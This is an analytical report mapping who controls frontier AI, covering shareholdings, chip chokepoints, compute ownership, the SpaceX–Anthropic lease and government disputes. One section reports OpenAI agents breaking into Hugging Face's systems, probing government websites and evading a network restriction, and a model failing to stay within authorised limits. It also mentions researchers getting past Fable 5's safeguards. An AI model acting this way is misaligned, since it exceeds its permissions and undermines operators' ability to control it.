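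The ranking was also a poor guide to the near future. Merrill Lynch was tenth and Lehman Brothers thirty-fourth in the 2007 data. In September 2008 Lehman went bankrupt and Merrill agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

Walmart had some of the highest revenue in the network but no control over other firms' revenue, because it held no shares in other transnational corporations. An AI developer with no such shareholdings would also score zero for control, however many businesses relied on its models.

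### Investors that are also suppliers

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, may add up to $15 billion more, and holds an economic stake of roughly 9 percent. The linear rule would treat that stake as 9 percent control. But Amazon's accounts list the holding as "nonvoting preferred stock", as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out, and the Class N shares that business partners have held since the listing have no ordinary vote either. Alphabet's stake also lacks ordinary votes, so Larry Page and Sergey Brin gain no voting control of Anthropic through Alphabet. Orbis records voting shares where it can, so a careful use of the method would assign none of these investors any control over Anthropic's board.

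Google, Amazon and Microsoft have leverage over Anthropic as its suppliers. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves some of the capacity idle. Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* reports that Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic after it committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud. In an OpenAI income statement that Cape Fear Advisors analysed, about 81 percent of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

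Anthropic warns in its prospectus that reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). But the partners' investments in Anthropic also make them less likely to act on such a conflict. If Amazon withdrew computing capacity from Anthropic, it would lose a large customer and reduce the value of a stake that has added billions of dollars to its reported profits. A map of cross-investments therefore needs to show both shareholdings and supply contracts, because they can give the same company opposing incentives.

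### Chips and the machines that make them

The supply chain for AI chips is most concentrated at its start. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest patterns on a chip. TSMC of Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced chips, including the ones Nvidia designs. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, a secondary source based on industry data from 2024 and 2025, puts TSMC's share above 90 percent. It puts SK Hynix of South Korea at 62 percent of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for GPUs, the most common type of AI chip.

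These are chokepoints, places where one supplier or its government can block others. A chokepoint gives more control the longer buyers would need to find a substitute. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which supply most of its computing capacity, so it could cope better than its rivals if Nvidia refused to sell to it. But TSMC makes TPUs as well, so Google would still depend on TSMC.

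The United States has used a chokepoint in the supply of AI chips against China. After it tightened export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official Nvidia shipments to China paused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. But Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. The controls evidently did not stop Chinese companies from getting AI chips, though they probably helped limit how many they got.

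A supplier's refusal also takes effect at different speeds along the chain. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories would struggle to expand over the following years, but installed chips would keep working. A cloud company, which rents out computers in its data centres, could cut off a customer the same day. The cloud company therefore matters far more than ASML for a forecast about the next model release, but the reverse may be true for a forecast about which countries can train frontier models in 2035.

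### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many AI chips each large company owns, using chip makers' accounts, analysts' estimates and data on individual sites. To add up different chips, it converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 according to their rated speed. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies together owned 71 percent of the world total, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

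The largest developers look quite different on a list of users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
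| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceX's AI unit (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer but owned very little of it. Its lead over Google DeepMind is uncertain because the estimated ranges for the two overlap almost entirely. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating compute. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran search, advertising and other products.

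The Herfindahl-Hirschman index shows how much concentration differs from one input to the next. When only the largest shares are known, they still give a minimum value for the index.

| Input | Known shares | Index | Effective holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced chip fabrication (2024–25) | TSMC over 90% | above 8,100 | below 1.3 |
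| GPUs (2023) | Nvidia 90% | at least 8,100 | at most 1.2 |
| Cloud services (2023) | Three largest companies 74% | at least 1,825 | at most 5.5 |
| AI compute owned (end of 2025) | Google 25%, five largest 71% | about 1,250 | about 8 |
| AI compute used by the five developers above (December 2025) | OpenAI 28% of their total | about 2,220 | 4.5 |

The cloud row comes from the OECD and covers all cloud services, so the split for AI computing may differ. The row for compute owned assumes that no owner outside the top five is large. Even with those reservations, ownership of AI compute is fairly spread out, while each of the first three inputs has a single dominant company.

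A developer inside a larger company also depends on its parent for chips. Google's management divides its chips among Google DeepMind, its other products and outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. Epoch's estimates give a wide interval for Google DeepMind because outsiders know little about how Google divides them. Someone at Google can in effect decide how much compute goes to its own laboratory and how much to a rival, but ownership figures don't show who that is.

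Individual data centres can be easier to trace, because construction is visible from above. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes infers a building's power capacity from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed these three sites as the largest on 6 November 2026. The owners and users come from its data on individual sites.

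| Data centre | Power for computing | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | SpaceX | SpaceX's AI unit, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the first two could easily be wrong. Even if it is right, that order would not last long, because the record for the largest site by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

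Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also uses "owner" loosely, assigning chips to companies without strict legal criteria. An outside investor may own part of a data centre through a joint venture, and a lender may have a claim on it if the company fails to repay a loan. Lenders rarely have any say in what the company trains there, but a bankruptcy could give them a say in who uses the data centre next.

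### What the SpaceX lease adds to the ownership data

A company that owns compute has the right to decide who uses it, subject to any promises it has made, and a developer that rents it can use it for as long as the contract lasts. Whether the owner can cut a developer off depends on the contract, each side's alternatives, and the losses a refusal would cause. Data on chips or buildings doesn't include these three factors, all of which have mattered in SpaceX's dealings with Anthropic.

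In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic Colossus 1, the data centre it had built to train its own model, Grok. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, equal to nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that Musk claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release did not mention such a right, and it was unclear whether the contract did. If the right exists and Musk can decide what counts as harm, he could block a substantial part of a competitor's work.

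The published terms soon changed. SpaceX's prospectus, in a passage that Willison quotes, listed a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and let either side leave on 90 days' notice. A week later Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* noted that SpaceX's filing did not mention six months. By October the two companies had amended the agreements. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared both companies' filings and found that the first date for giving notice had moved from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Under the June terms either side could have left by early November 2026, but under the amended terms the earliest exits are in April and May 2027. A table of owners and users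 would have missed this change, because SpaceX was the landlord and Anthropic the tenant on both dates.

How serious a threat 90 days' notice poses depends on how quickly Anthropic could replace the capacity. If that took nine months, Anthropic would face a six-month gap. It has agreements with other suppliers, and Upstox lists up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another 5 from Google and Broadcom, and the Microsoft deal. Much of that capacity does not exist yet, however, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud whom Roytburg interviewed, expects Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

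A refusal would also cost SpaceX revenue. Once it has delivered all the capacity, which both companies expect in December 2026, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's updated prospectus. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than eleven times the revenue of SpaceX's AI business in the first quarter of 2026, when that business made an operating loss of about $2.5 billion. If SpaceX ended the lease and needed four months to find another tenant at the same price, it would lose $12.4 billion in revenue. If another tenant were already waiting, it would lose almost nothing. A shortage of compute therefore strengthens SpaceX's position, because Anthropic would find it harder to get capacity elsewhere and SpaceX could replace it more quickly.

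After reports that Anthropic might leave in mid-2027, Musk said that SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back but that he expected the opposite. Either claim could be true or a bargaining position. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80 percent chance of lasting another two years, and he attributed the remaining risk mainly to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

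Refusing service may cost the large cloud companies more than it would cost SpaceX. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A company that has spent its cash on data centres needs tenants to pay for them. The long minimum commitments also tie Anthropic to its suppliers, but they do not establish when a supplier may suspend service. A forecaster would need to see the suspension clause before listing Amazon or Google as able to stop a training run.

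A landlord also has power over only some decisions. SpaceX might be able to end a training run, but it can't choose the training data, decide which safety tests to run or order Anthropic to release the resulting model. Moore's claim to Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre controls the application of AI therefore goes too far. A control map should list SpaceX beside the decision to halt a run, with the notice period, but not beside the decision to release a model.

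### Access over the internet and open weights

Most users of frontier models send requests over the internet to a model running on chips they neither own nor rent. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters can decide which records to send, what instructions to add, whether a doctor checks each letter and when to change supplier. It cannot inspect or alter the model's parameters, prevent the provider from changing the safeguards, or keep using a version that the provider has retired. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can refuse any request or close the account. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users could not run GPT-4o themselves, but many complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

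Cloud companies often sell developers' models to customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Hindustan Times reports that such sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favour their own models. A customer who buys this way depends on two companies, either of which can end the service. A customer refused by one cloud company could go to another, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models, but a refusal by Anthropic would apply everywhere. The OECD warns that developers could also give large established firms preferential access to their most capable models, leaving other customers with weaker ones.

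A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer refuse anyone access to that model. Anyone who has downloaded the files can copy them, run the model offline and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can delete the files from its own website, but other people's copies will still work. The developer keeps some formal authority through the licence, but to enforce its terms it would have to find each offender and go to court. It also still decides whether to publish its next model. A developer that offers a model only over the internet can publish the parameters later, but it cannot undo publication, so a forecaster can treat the loss of control over a published model as permanent.

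Control over an open-weight model passes to whoever can run it, but running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it takes at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hospital could rent that many, but few individuals could buy them. Many users instead pay a cloud company to run the model. That company can close their accounts, as the provider of a closed model can, but they can take the same open-weight model to another host.

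Open-weight models also weaken closed providers' control. In 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI. A customer refused by every closed provider would therefore fall only a few months behind, as long as some developer kept publishing open-weight models of that quality.

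## Disputes that showed who could decide

An open dispute is the closest thing a forecaster has to an experiment on effective control. Two parties want different outcomes, each uses whatever leverage it has, and the result can be compared with what the documents would have predicted. Five questions make one dispute comparable with another:

1. Who had formal authority over the decision?
2. Who objected?
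3. What leverage did each side use?
4. Who prevailed?
5. Which entry on the control map should change, and by how much?

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear formal authority to do so, because the non-profit controlled the company and four of the board's six members supported the dismissal. Investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

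Altman objected, as did the board's chairman, Greg Brockman, the main investors and nearly all the staff. They had leverage because they could leave. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its models, so much of the work could have continued without the board.

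Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, but the directors won some concessions. The fourth stayed, and Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after an outside law firm had reviewed the affair.

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how far such an event should move an entry on the map. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster had been 80 percent sure that the board could dismiss a chief executive whom the staff supported. If that was true, a reversal within five days had perhaps a 5 percent chance of happening. If it was false, the chance was perhaps 60 percent. The rule multiplies each belief by the chance of what then happened:

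0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The forecaster's confidence falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12), or 25 percent.

The new entry should keep the board's right of dismissal but note that it depends on the consent of most of the staff. It should also record the conditions under which OpenAI's employees prevailed. Another employer was ready to take all of them, and they stood to lose money if a planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, fell through. A board might well succeed in dismissing a chief executive who was unpopular with the staff. The entry should not assign the power to Microsoft, which received a non-voting observer's seat and gave it up the following year.

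### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its non-profit would no longer control. The board could adopt the plan, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could go to court over the use of a charity's assets. Delay also strengthened their position, because some of the money that investors had promised depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025.

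In May 2025, after talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general, OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) describes months of tense exchanges with California's attorney general before the restructuring went through in October 2025. The restructuring gave OpenAI a conventional share structure that investors wanted, but the officials kept a charity in charge of the company.

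This case is unusually informative because OpenAI published its plan before the attorneys general had finished reviewing it. The plan shows what the company would have done otherwise, which is the baseline that Dahl's measure M requires. We cannot attribute the whole difference between the plan and the outcome to the attorneys general, since former employees, charities and Elon Musk also opposed the plan. But the map should now show that the attorneys general can reshape a change in who controls OpenAI, and that they last did so in 2025. The episode is much weaker evidence that they could stop a model release.

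Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had neither a vote nor shares. His leverage was a lawsuit he filed in 2024. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring. A nine-person jury unanimously rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once.

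OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict did not settle whether the conversion was lawful or whether a court would have undone it if he had sued in time. Musk announced an appeal, and SFist notes that an antitrust question also remained unresolved. A map of who controls AI should give Musk no present power over OpenAI's structure, but his defeat does not prove that courts are unable to change that structure.

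### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over a contract. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the contract was worth $200 million, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer with models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

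Anthropic had formal authority to set its terms, and the department had formal authority to buy from someone else. The lawsuits concerned whether the department could also keep other companies from using Claude in their work for it.

| Date (2026) | Measure or ruling |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announce that they will remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain |
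| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds a "supply chain risk"; the department then orders Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days and bars contractors from using them in its work |
| Before 8 April | A federal court in California temporarily blocks the wider government ban |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refuses to suspend the department's own exclusion while the case continues |
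| 27 August | The California court sets aside the designation made under one procurement statute |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the exclusion under another statute, by two votes to one |

The order of the spring rulings given here follows Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, published just after the April refusal. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), published three months later, gives the opposite order.

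The final rulings differ because the courts applied different statutes. The statute in the California case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Judge Rita Lin found that openly enforcing a contract's restrictions was neither. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that officials had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". The statute in the Washington case covers any person who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that description, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's honest and upfront restrictions.

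Who prevailed depends on the decision. The department won the power to exclude Claude, at least for now. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Associated Press it was considering further review. But the department had originally wanted Claude without the restrictions, and it did not get that. In Dahl's terms, it had much power over contractors' purchases but little over Anthropic's terms of use, even after imposing an exceptionally severe sanction. The map should therefore continue to show Anthropic as deciding the terms of use, and add the defence secretary as deciding whether to admit a model to military supply chains.

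Under the majority's reading, any other developer that trains a model to refuse military tasks could face the same exclusion. Some may drop such limits before the department asks, and their contracts would then be clearer evidence of the department's power than Anthropic's is.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

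Anthropic had formal authority over the release, while the Commerce Department relied on its power to control exports. Lawfare explains that the department's rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and that the department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter. Lawfare considers this legal basis plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review is more doubtful, because the letter cited a provision on military intelligence users from a defined set of countries but covered all foreigners, and because an exemption for widely distributed software might have applied.

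Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the danger after researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too, but it complied with the directive. An administration official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to deal with the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

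*In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, from The Executive Brief, reports that officials first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information without committing himself. The account is second-hand and relies on unnamed officials. If it is right, it comes close to supplying both terms of Dahl's subtraction within a few days. Anthropic kept the model available after a request but removed it the same day after an order, so the order's M for this decision was close to 1.

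Anthropic negotiated its way back. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, at the cost of flagging more harmless requests. It also promised the government four things:

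- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, for testing before release
- prompt warnings about serious ways around the safeguards
- staff and computing capacity for joint research
- work on a common, voluntary standard for the industry

Some of these promises continued existing cooperation, so the government did not gain all of them from the order. But the government clearly prevailed on whether the model stayed on the market.

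The Fable 5 case shows that a map of who controls AI can't be drawn from the statutes alone. The statutes gave the president no clear power to keep a model from American customers, and the order did not claim one. Its restriction on foreigners cut off Americans too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. The map should therefore show that the Commerce Department can take a model off the American market by letter, that it did so in June 2026, and that no court has ruled on the practice. It should also note that the same order would leave American users connected if developers learn to verify nationality.

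Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the letter had needed no interagency review and that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process Trump had set up by executive order in June. Under that process, developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release.

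OpenAI had already faced a milder version of this pressure. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a government request. OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The order to Anthropic may have made later requests harder to refuse, but two companies in different circumstances can't establish that, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for complying.

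### The stops that OpenAI ordered itself

OpenAI's other stops in 2026 followed failures of its own controls. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that was preparing its latest models for release. On 20 September an agent in a training run evaded a network restriction, and OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

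| Stop | Who ordered it | Known resistance | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Anthropic objected but complied | Commerce Department |
| Wide release of GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI objected to a lasting practice | OpenAI formally, with the government's agreement in practice |
| Release-focused training, August | OpenAI | None | OpenAI |
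| Tool-using work on the most capable models, September | OpenAI | None | OpenAI |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI | None | OpenAI |

The last three rows are a different kind of evidence from the first. OpenAI had formal authority over its own training and releases, and no known opponent tried to keep the work going. The pauses therefore show that the company could carry out a decision to stop, which was useful to know after it had failed to end its agents' unauthorised communication. They don't show who would have won if, say, the chief executive had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra and the foundation's safety committee had not.

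It is also not publicly clear who made the decisions. Management, the company's board or the safety committee may have made them, and the map should leave the name blank until a document or witness shows who did. Outside pressure may also have contributed. OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the Fable 5 order had been issued only three months earlier. OpenAI may have stopped partly to avoid a similar order.

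### The pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to require the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's board had formal authority to change the policy, since the earlier version let it approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders could criticise the change, but customers, governments and the public had no right to enforce the old text. Anthropic prevailed because it had written the rule and was also the party bound by it.

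Control maps should never have shown the pledge as a limit on Anthropic comparable to a statute, because Anthropic could withdraw it. The pledge was better evidence of what the company intended at the time. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general are firmer, because someone outside the company can enforce them. Dropping the pledge is also weak evidence that Anthropic will not pause in future. In August 2026, six months after dropping it, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pledge's effect is unknown, because Anthropic never faced a public test of it while it was in force.

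### The White House accord and its overseer

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company would have internal controls over its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government has no legal means of enforcing it.

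Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Hegseth, a party to the dispute with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force has 120 days to report to Trump, until about 1 February 2027.

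The task force first met in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the members adopted a charter and commissioned a study of three areas of risk, including control of models and accountability for them. Clayton said they had also agreed on how to implement the accord. A day later he described the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and said the force was considering mandatory incident reporting. Democratic critics objected that Congress had not authorised the initiative.

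Officials met the signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
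| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Forecasters can check whether companies meet these dates, but compliance would be modest evidence of government control. A developer that already has a safety team and outside evaluators can comply without changing much, like the drivers on Dahl's street corner who were keeping right anyway. The companies also hire the auditors. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a release because an auditor objects, or being penalized for missing a deadline. The penalty could well come through the Commerce Department's letters, so forecasters should consider the accord and the letters together. Until such a delay or penalty occurs, the map should list the accord as influence over internal controls and show that developers still decide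 whether to train and release models.

### Proposals for public ownership

The government could also gain authority by becoming a shareholder. Kalash (2026) writes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. In June Trump suggested taking stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI so that the taxpayer would be "essentially a partner", according to Daily Maverick. The government had already taken about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in 2025.

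Daily Maverick describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill as a one-time tax of 50 percent on certain companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, take board seats and pay dividends to citizens.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give the government no say over the board unless it came with special terms, because only the foundation appoints the directors. A fund with exactly half of the votes in an ordinary company could block any resolution and would need only one other shareholder to pass one. At Anthropic, half of the equity would not give the fund that power, because the founders' special share carries a majority of general votes. The board seats in Sanders's proposal would therefore matter more there than the stock.

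Kalash favours small, passive stakes held by a separate fund whose votes are capped or suspended. He worries that a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once. This is the opposite of the worry in most discussion of nationalisation, because the stake might make the government less willing to use powers it already has. A map should therefore record both the votes that come with a stake and any later change in how strictly the government regulates the company. For now the proposals are only possible changes to the map. The OpenAI stake would become an actual entry once terms were signed, and Sanders's tax would need an act of Congress.

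### What open disputes leave out

Public disputes are a biased sample of disagreements. Suppose an agency has 100 disagreements with developers. In 85 of them, the developer expects to lose and gives way in private. The other 15 become public, and the agency wins 5. A researcher who relied on news reports would conclude that the agency wins 33 percent of the time, when it actually wins 90 percent. In 1984, the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein described a similar effect in lawsuits. Parties tend to settle when the outcome is clear, so a disproportionate share of the cases that reach trial are close ones.

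The bias can also run the other way, making governments look more powerful than they are. Officials may choose disputes they expect to win, and companies may publicise orders they resent but not requests they refused without consequence. Nobody knows how many such refusals there were in 2026, so we can't calculate the share of government demands that succeeded.

The cases are few, and they overlap. Almost all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and both of Anthropic's disputes were with the Trump administration. The cases reveal little about Google DeepMind, where a disagreement over a release could be settled in a private meeting, or about Chinese developers, whose regulators test a service before the public sees it. Counting the Pentagon dispute and the Fable 5 order as two independent tests of government power would exaggerate the evidence, because the same officials and mistrust may have affected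 both.

These disputes left many important powers untested. None showed whether Anthropic's trust could use its board majority against the founders, whether a cloud company could cut off a developer during a training run, or whether the European Commission could make an American company recall a model. A forecaster can mark such powers "untested" and give a wide range of estimates based on similar powers elsewhere.

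Finally, a dispute changes the arrangement it tests. OpenAI has had different directors since 2023 and a different legal structure since 2025, so a second attempt to dismiss Altman would take place under different conditions. Anthropic now gives officials earlier access to its models, so they could object before a release, leaving no public order to observe. The entry therefore needs to record both when someone last used a power and what the parties changed afterwards.

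## Earlier maps compared with later outcomes

A persistence forecast assumes that whoever controls AI today will still control it at some later date. Checking how much of an old map is still true tests this assumption directly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published a suitable map, *AI Foundation Models*, on 18 September 2023, ten months after the launch of ChatGPT. It covers the suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models. It treats chip factories only in general terms and is not concerned with company boards, so the table below uses other records of the time for those two subjects.

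### Six layers in 2023 and 2026

| Layer | September 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | TSMC makes most advanced AI chips | The same |
| Chip design | Nvidia is the main supplier; Google has its own chips, the TPUs | The same, with more companies using TPUs |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead; OpenAI has to use Microsoft | The same three lead; OpenAI also uses Oracle, and Anthropic uses SpaceX |
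| Leading developers | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | The same |
| Company governance | A non-profit board runs OpenAI; Anthropic is private | OpenAI has a new structure and largely new directors; Anthropic is listed, and its founders hold a majority of general votes |
| Government role | US: voluntary commitments; EU: a draft law; China: binding rules for public services | US: a voluntary accord, plus orders under export-control law; EU: an enforceable law; China: binding rules |

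The leading companies in the first four layers have hardly changed, but their contracts with one another have. In a 2023 report, the CMA listed Google as Anthropic's cloud partner. A week after the report came out, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in January 2025. The report's more general observation, that developers without their own data centres sought partnerships with large cloud companies, has held up better. Some developers told the CMA that such a partnership was "critically important". OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on other companies' data centres, though each now uses several providers.

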